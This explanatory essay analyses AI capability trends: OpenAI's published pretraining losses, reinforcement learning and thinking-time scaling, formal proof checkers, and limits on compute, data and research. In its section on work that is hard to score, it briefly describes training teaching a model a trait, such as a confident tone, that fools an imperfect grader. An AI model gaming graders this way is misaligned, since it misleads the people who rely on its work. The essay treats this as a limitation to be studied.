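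Sinha and colleagues also tested whether mistakes are independent. They gave models a list pairing words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, so only poor execution could cause a failure. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step declined as the task went on, which would not happen if mistakes were independent.

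Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. The researchers tested for another cause by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn when it reasoned first.

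When mistakes lead to more mistakes, the tasks a model can complete become considerably shorter. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with every step, the model has an even chance of completing 47 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. A model that corrects nine out of ten of its errors has an even chance of completing 693 steps, although it still gets only 99% of them right at the first attempt. That improvement could come entirely from training after pretraining, with no change in the pretraining loss.

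The formula is also misleading when most of the difficulty lies in one step. If a research project depends on choosing the right question, and a model chooses badly half the time, the project has only a 50% chance of success even if the model completes the other 500 steps flawlessly. The large multiples in the table therefore apply more to long routine work than to work that depends on judgment.

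### OpenAI's record from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Outsiders had to guess at the losses of OpenAI's models until Pachocki published them on 22 November 2026. This gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but Pachocki thought it more urgent to give the industry a shared measure to base safety standards on. The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into average probabilities.

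| Model or range | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The fall was very uneven. Scores stayed flat for a long time, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz notes. It brought a huge improvement by GPT-6.2, and an internal model has scored lower still.

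GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had called Orion, so its results help answer gwern's question. It predicted text better than its predecessors, but its disappointing performance in mathematics and science suggests that better prediction wasn't enough to do well in those subjects without the later training that teaches a model to reason.

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out the internal model. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and ranges from four to ten according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026),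 a Swedish news report.

Raschka had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau and took OpenAI's figures as confirmation, but would still like to see the loss plotted against training compute, since a scaling law relates the two. OpenAI plotted it against dates, and without the compute figures we can't tell whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute or used much more of it.

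The compute needed for a given fall also depends on the floor for this test text, which OpenAI has not published. The next table shows how many times more compute each fall would take if training methods stayed the same. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the exponents come from the older laws, which were fitted to other text.

| Assumed exponent and floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
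|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05, no floor | 37 times | 7 times |
| α = 0.15, no floor | 3 times | 2 times |
| α = 0.15, floor of 0.4 | 10 times | 4 times |
| α = 0.15, floor of 0.6 | 82 times | 46 times |

If the floor were 0.7, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 0.69. As a model gets close to the floor, each further reduction takes much more compute, and we can't tell from the dates alone how close OpenAI is. Pachocki allows that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. These would lower a, or perhaps improve α, but they could not lower the floor.

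### How far to trust the measurements

The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, as the company acknowledges, so each measured loss is less certain. But every model was tested on the same text, so a passage that was unusually hard for one was probably hard for the others too, and comparing the models removes much of this error. The error that remains is unlikely to account for a fall of 0.15.

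The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more specific problem. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had about 100,000 different tokens, and the one for GPT-4o has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them and each is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 910 / 950, or about 0.96 per token.

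Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this change. If it didn't, the figures understate the improvement during the flat stretch after GPT-4. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Recent models have had more training on code, so their loss on code could drop sharply even if they improved much less on other text. That would matter for whether progress is levelling off, because the curve would then reflect a change in what OpenAI trained its models on, and only partly a change in how well they learn.

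Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on this from 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of their pretrained versions on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. Loss and release date together accurately predicted scores on Epoch AI's capability index, and the kind of text used to measure loss made little difference.

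This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the developers of those 19 models did, and Ivanov is unsure whether the results carry over to closed models. OpenAI could settle this by publishing losses for the same 13 models on ordinary prose. Until it does, it is reasonable to accept that pretraining improved in 2026, but the exact speed-up remains uncertain.

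### A new trend or a late catch-up

Even an accurate curve wouldn't show why the loss began to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) proposes an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power it couldn't use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. Gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more exciting explanation should have to improve on it.

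The 2020 law is compatible with this. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 37 times the compute. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a 37-fold increase takes about two and a half years. A company that had made no progress since 2023 could therefore have made up the whole difference by 2026 without any change in the law. Better training methods would have reduced the compute it needed.

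Anthropic's figures provide a partial check on whether OpenAI was catching up, because a catch-up at OpenAI shouldn't speed up anyone else. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, METR concluded that the company's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, when OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies tested their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The shapes suggest that much of OpenAI's sharp acceleration was catching up, with perhaps a milder acceleration across the industry.

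A company can use up a backlog of improvements and idle computing power only once. If that is most of what happened in 2026, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, with each step costing more than the last. If new methods are lowering *a* each year, the fast decline could continue for as long as researchers keep finding them. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

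A flat loss curve can be mistaken for a ceiling on pretraining. By late 2025 the loss had been flat for a long time, but it began to fall again within months.

### Why capability scores did not jump as well

If better prediction makes models more capable, capability scores should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows this. On 5 December, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarises. They present it as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

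They suggest that a model's score depends on how well the pretrained model predicts text and how much the finished model gains from writing more tokens before it answers. Better use of this thinking time raises test scores while the loss hardly changes. For example, Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. On both indices, models can write as much as they need, so each index combines the two kinds of progress in one number.

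The balance between better use of tokens and better prediction has changed over time in OpenAI's models. As an invented example, suppose an index rose by 15 points a year before 2026, with 13 points coming from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction. If those contributions changed to 5 and 10 in 2026, the index would still rise by 15 points a year, but the loss would fall several times faster. A steady total can hide a large change in its parts, as the growth of components per chip did.

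The timing fits, because progress sped up on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a programming test. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so they can benefit less from extra work.

Alternatively, the recent fall in loss may have added less capability than earlier falls of the same size. The models may have become better at predicting details of code that make little difference to most tasks. Researchers could test the two explanations by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens and comparing the scores. If the METR researchers are right, those scores should show a clear acceleration in 2026. If they show no such acceleration, better prediction probably adds less capability than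 it used to.

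## How reinforcement learning and thinking time add gains, and where they flatten

While OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed, its models kept improving through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and through longer thinking time, which this training made worthwhile.

### How a score changes the model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure for mathematics. At each step of training, the model gets 48 problems with known answers and writes 16 attempts at each. An attempt consists of up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution. A program scores every attempt, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the others at the same problem:

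advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at that problem

If 3 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is about 0.19, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.81 and each wrong one has −0.19. Training makes the tokens in each attempt slightly more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. The adjusted model then tries the next 48 problems.

Because the score applies to the whole attempt, a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive idea. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful ones. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop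 a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

### Why the loss stays still

According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote on 4 December that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought large gains in capability but almost no change in loss. That is partly because developers measure the loss before this stage of training, and partly because loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, which is a different skill from solving problems. If most people who write about a certain kind of integral use a clumsy method, a good predictor will expect that method. Reinforcement learning can raise the probability that the model uses a better method from 10% to 90% without improving its predictions of what people write. Thinking time does not improve those predictions either. OpenAI found that written-out reasoning does not lower the loss, overfeed.news reports.

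GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, 20 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica cites a score of 149 for o3, but Epoch AI's table lists 147. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, a 20-point gain would have taken about 3.3 years.

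### What thinking time buys

A model's score typically rises linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to answer. Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that a hundredfold increase in this computation often takes a model from about 20% to about 80% on reasoning-heavy tests such as the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 percentage points. The table applies this to a model that starts at 1,000 tokens per question, at an invented price of $10 per million tokens.

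| Thinking tokens | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| 10,000 | 50% | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 100,000 | 80% | $1.00 | $1.25 |

The score quadruples while the cost of a correct answer rises 25-fold. The line must start to flatten before 100%, and Ord thinks it is the middle of an S-curve. Some models' scores level off below 80%.

Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens useful. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic had probably developed it from. When both wrote answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long. Early reasoning models may have cost only about 1% more to train than the models they came from, but getting their best results cost 30 times as much per question.

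This burden may not last for any particular task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that a given level of capability gets five to ten times cheaper each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The estimate may be too optimistic, because developers often get these savings by training a small model to imitate a large one, and such models do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

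Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different customers. Customers who don't need the newest capabilities can wait for prices to fall, but those who always want the best available answer will keep paying for long reasoning. That cost could limit how widely people use the newest capabilities even if models continue to improve.

### The rising price of reinforcement learning

More reinforcement learning also raises scores in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but the line is half as steep. In OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in this training raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 similarly shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

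Ord combined these slopes with two earlier estimates of how thinking time compares with training. The table shows how much each input would have to grow to match the gain from one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Input | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100 times |
| Thinking time | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 1,000,000 times |

Ord calls the last figure an educated guess. It is so high partly because a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but only a single score for thousands of tokens in reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that each arithmetic operation in reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information as one in pretraining.

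Scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to total training compute at first, because developers started with so little of it. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, using ten times more adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, using ten times more makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Another millionfold increase would take a million data centres like xAI's, which has 200,000 chips. Ord therefore expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before reinforcement learning stopped yielding gains for little extra compute.

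Epoch AI objects that the slopes come from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lack numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. The procedure that Khatri and colleagues recommend improved more than twice as steeply as a common alternative, although in tests that used far less compute than o1 or o3. Ord's arithmetic is sound for a fixed method, but his forecast holds only if methods stop improving. Capability scores kept rising at about the same pace after GPT-5, but OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve again by early 2026, so the scores don't show whether gains from reinforcement learning had flattened.

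### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues set out to predict where a training run will level off. They used this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. In an invented example, a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 hours on one graphics chip and B at 1.

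| Chip-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 points |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 points |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 2.1 points |

The experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly with a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers held back 1,000 mathematics problems for testing, fitted the curve to the early part of each run, and kept training to see whether the prediction held. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

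The ceiling depended on choices that have little to do with mathematics. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Much of the problem was rounding error, which someone who saw only the first curve might have mistaken for a limit of the method. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. Using a larger model also raised it, and the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other changes, such as reducing chips' idle time, mainly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

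A ceiling of this kind applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, and it may be hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line with no ceiling to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened, as expected from the S-curve.

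### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its best existing ideas more often. They test this by comparing the share of problems a model solves in one attempt with the share it solves at least once in many attempts. If a model's success rate on a problem is p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Here is an invented test with two problems.

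| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 1,024 attempts | 100% | 50% |

Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained with reinforcement learning does better on a single attempt but can no longer solve some problems the raw model could solve. Sceptics took this to mean that the raw model sets the limit. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues found in the same year that much longer training could widen the range of problems a model solves.

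Cheng and colleagues found that, on mathematics tests, their trained models usually did better than the raw models with one attempt and worse with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task the raw model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the raw model's 16 answers. On one programming question, the raw model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a much faster search. But 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the raw model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 85% of cases.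 Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model picks its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

In practice, the distinction matters less for long tasks. If a proof needs twenty good choices in a row and a model makes each with a probability of 10%, it will find the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed 12% of the time. Training has then put the proof within reach, even though the model could already make each choice some of the time. But if the sceptics are right that training mostly selects among existing strategies, its gains will shrink as the best ones become near-certain, and further progress will need a better pretrained model.

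### What proof checkers have made possible

Mathematics can be scored more reliably than any other field, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

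A proof that long would be worthless without a checker. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million would be right is about 1 in 24 million. With a checker, the model can find and repair each error as it goes, so length is no longer an obstacle.

Other famous problems were solved in the same months. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann proof. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did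 Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI also states in its papers that infinitely many exist, but the check of one space does not verify that statement.

These successes don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed by itself. OpenAI says its groundbreaking mathematics began with a model that had a much lower pretraining loss, so better prediction probably helped. People also contributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to another where two ideas could perhaps be combined, and says that Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end.

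Still, the results rule out a low ceiling for AI on work that can be checked. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

### Work that nobody can score quickly

Much expert work doesn't fit that description. Cheng and colleagues' modest training run involved about 1.6 million attempts (512 problems, 16 attempts at each, 200 steps). An expert who needed ten minutes to grade each attempt would take about 137 working years to grade them all. The outcome of a business strategy or a choice of research topic may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun the same situation 16 times to compare the results.

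Experts and automatic graders also make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts are good, and a grader passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It will pass 45 good attempts and 95 bad ones. If the mistakes are random, good attempts are still more likely to pass than bad ones, so the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. But when the bad attempts that pass share a trait, such as a confident tone, training teaches the model that trait, and the grader becomes less reliable the longer training goes on.

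Developers hope to get around this with graders that follow written criteria. For a letter of tax advice, an expert's list might award three points for citing the right provision and two for giving the deadline, and deduct five for an invented source. A second model applies the list to each attempt, and the total is the score. This replaces one vague question with several that are easier to answer, and an expert has to write each list only once. But the list contains only what the expert managed to put into words, which was also Feigenbaum's bottleneck with expert systems. A letter can meet every criterion and still answer the wrong question. Khatri and colleagues suggest studying graders that reason at length, and scores for parts of an attempt instead of only the end result.

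Skill learned on checkable tasks might also carry over to other tasks, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments it did so unpredictably. They trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones with more varied training may transfer skills better.

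Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor feedback in training could explain part of that gap, but real work also involves unclear instructions and background knowledge that benchmarks don't include.

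### A new S-curve or a higher ceiling

Reasoning models look like a new source of growth in AI capability, since the capability index has climbed about twice as fast ever since they appeared. If they were a one-off improvement, scores would have jumped once and then risen at the old rate. A new source of growth would keep scores rising faster for as long as it lasted.

The shift to large-scale reinforcement learning may speed up each company's progress only once. The forum writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still running, observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that this shift caused both speed-ups and that Anthropic made it later, though many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems that help with programming. The data are sparse, but neither company's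 rate has visibly doubled twice. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's recent acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

Reinforcement learning and thinking time seem to have started a new S-curve, whose ceiling rises with the quality of the pretrained model. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore multiply each other's effects, much as in Ge and colleagues' model. Most later refinements, such as more exact arithmetic or longer reasoning, have raised the ceiling or sped up the climb without starting another curve. Reliable graders for law, medicine or management would do more, because those fields would start near the bottom of the curve that mathematics has already climbed. Without such graders, progress in those fields will depend mainly on better pretraining and on how much skill carries over from checkable work.

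## Whether computing power, data and research effort can keep growing

Better pretraining comes from more computing and from methods that get more out of it. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips carry out. Algorithmic efficiency is how much the developer gets from each operation. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. A developer that also doubles its physical compute can train a model as good as the old method would produce with six times the original compute.

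*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the growth of effective compute from the three trends in the table.

| Trend | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 11 times |

They round the product down to 10. Multiplying the first two rows gives 3.75, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used in the largest training runs.

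Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of yearly gains ranging from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for all stages of training. The compute needed to match the pretraining loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The study that produced the 1.5-fold estimate for small models found a 2.5-fold yearly gain for the largest ones. If that is right, a company that stopped building larger models would also gain less from new methods.

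A shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress in another way, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for the final training of models.

### Chips, electricity, money and text

The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Demand may be growing even faster. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in a newsletter that Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that computing could become ten times as expensive in the coming years. A tenfold rise would undo almost six years of improvement in computing per dollar. It would shift chips from uses that earn little, such as generating short videos, to those that earn more, without reducing the total number of chips. AI research would probably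 be among the last uses to lose them. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots do much of the work of making chips.

Electricity use grows more slowly than computing because newer chips need less energy per operation. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year and energy efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, as Koomey found for computers in general, electricity use grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that uses 1 gigawatt today, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 100 gigawatts in five years, a fifth of average US electricity use. AI chips may improve faster than this, but that would delay such demand by only a few years.

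In 2024, Epoch AI judged that electricity and chip manufacturing would limit training runs most up to 2030. It still thought a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be possible by then, which is about the size that fourfold yearly growth would produce. Genewein and colleagues also think growth might continue to the end of the decade without a major obstacle, but they consider it just as possible that today's methods will reach their limits by then.

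Of the three trends, spending most clearly has to slow. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today, a round figure for illustration, and spending grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would cost $98 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. Revenue from better models already pays for more chips, but it would have to grow as fast as spending. If spending levelled off and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 18 months instead of 11. This is optimistic, because it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate with fewer chips for experiments.

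Text is the only one of these inputs that developers can't simply buy more of. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, model size and training text grow in proportion, so a developer with four times the compute needs twice the text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. That year, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. A developer that started from 15 trillion and doubled its text every year would be training on the whole stock in a little over four years.

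Models can generate more training data themselves, by attempting problems or by acting in simulations and the real world, and Genewein and colleagues think this may overcome the shortage of human text fairly smoothly. This method works best for tasks where a program can find and discard the mistakes, so the shortage would probably do more harm in fields that depend on judgment.

### The Stanford panel's warning

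A panel of twelve experts has concluded that several of these limits are already close. The panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its findings on 10 November 2026 as the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which assesses the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits more compute and data with the main advances of the past five years, but now finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel thinks further gains will have to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

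Chips, training runs and spending were all still multiplying every year in the latest estimates. The panel had predicted that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and twelve days after it reported, OpenAI published the record showing its pretraining loss falling faster than before.

Still, continued growth doesn't refute the panel on cost, because growth can be both expensive and fast for as long as someone pays. OpenAI's record is stronger evidence against an immediate shortage of data, but it covers only code, which models can generate and test themselves. The panel forecasts a change in where progress comes from. If smarter algorithms took over from larger training runs, capability could keep rising while the growth of physical compute slowed.

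### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. It then follows that the two growth rates are proportional:

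future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the number of doublings per year. If compute had been doubling every six months and slowed to doubling once a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7. The table shows the delay if that slowdown began two years from now.

| Increase in time horizon | Time needed on the old trend | Time needed with the slowdown | Delay |
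|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 21 months | 21 months | None |
| 32-fold | 35 months | 46 months | 11 months |
| 256-fold | 56 months | 88 months | 32 months |

A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend.

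To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are built with the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. The time horizon rose with compute along nearly the same line in both families, with some flattening among the largest models. They call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

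Models have since moved ahead of the trend they used. METR estimated, very roughly, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from there. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028, before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect. The slowdown would then mainly delay longer tasks and higher success rates.

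The forecast also excludes by assumption the possibility that AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress without more chips.

### Limits that people choose

Public opposition can also slow growth. In the week before the Stanford report, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Ana Maria Constantin. Companies can look for other sites, but a refusal delays them even when they have the chips and the money.

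Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. According to Clark, some 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government in a statement to help them pace AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposed a law that would make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

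The six-week delay to pretraining will probably make little difference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in December and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the training run with better methods than it would have had in November. A waiting period before each new model joins the research would instead affect how fast AI can contribute to its own improvement.

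### When AI does the research

AI companies already delegate parts of their research to their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

Whether such help can keep progress accelerating depends on a race between research effort and difficulty. A simplified version of the equation that Cunningham and colleagues use is:

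growth rate of efficiency = k × research effort / efficiency^β

Here k is a constant, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. With a fixed research effort, if the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 24 and the third 48. Laboratories have avoided this slowdown by adding staff. Their total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, much faster than the growth Bloom and colleagues found behind Moore's Law.

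AI adds a feedback loop to the equation, because better methods produce better models, which then add to the research effort. The result depends on how much research effort each doubling of efficiency adds. The table assumes that β is 1 and that nobody hires more people or buys more chips.

| Research effort after each doubling of efficiency | Work needed for the next doubling | Months per doubling | Growth |
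|---|---|---|---|
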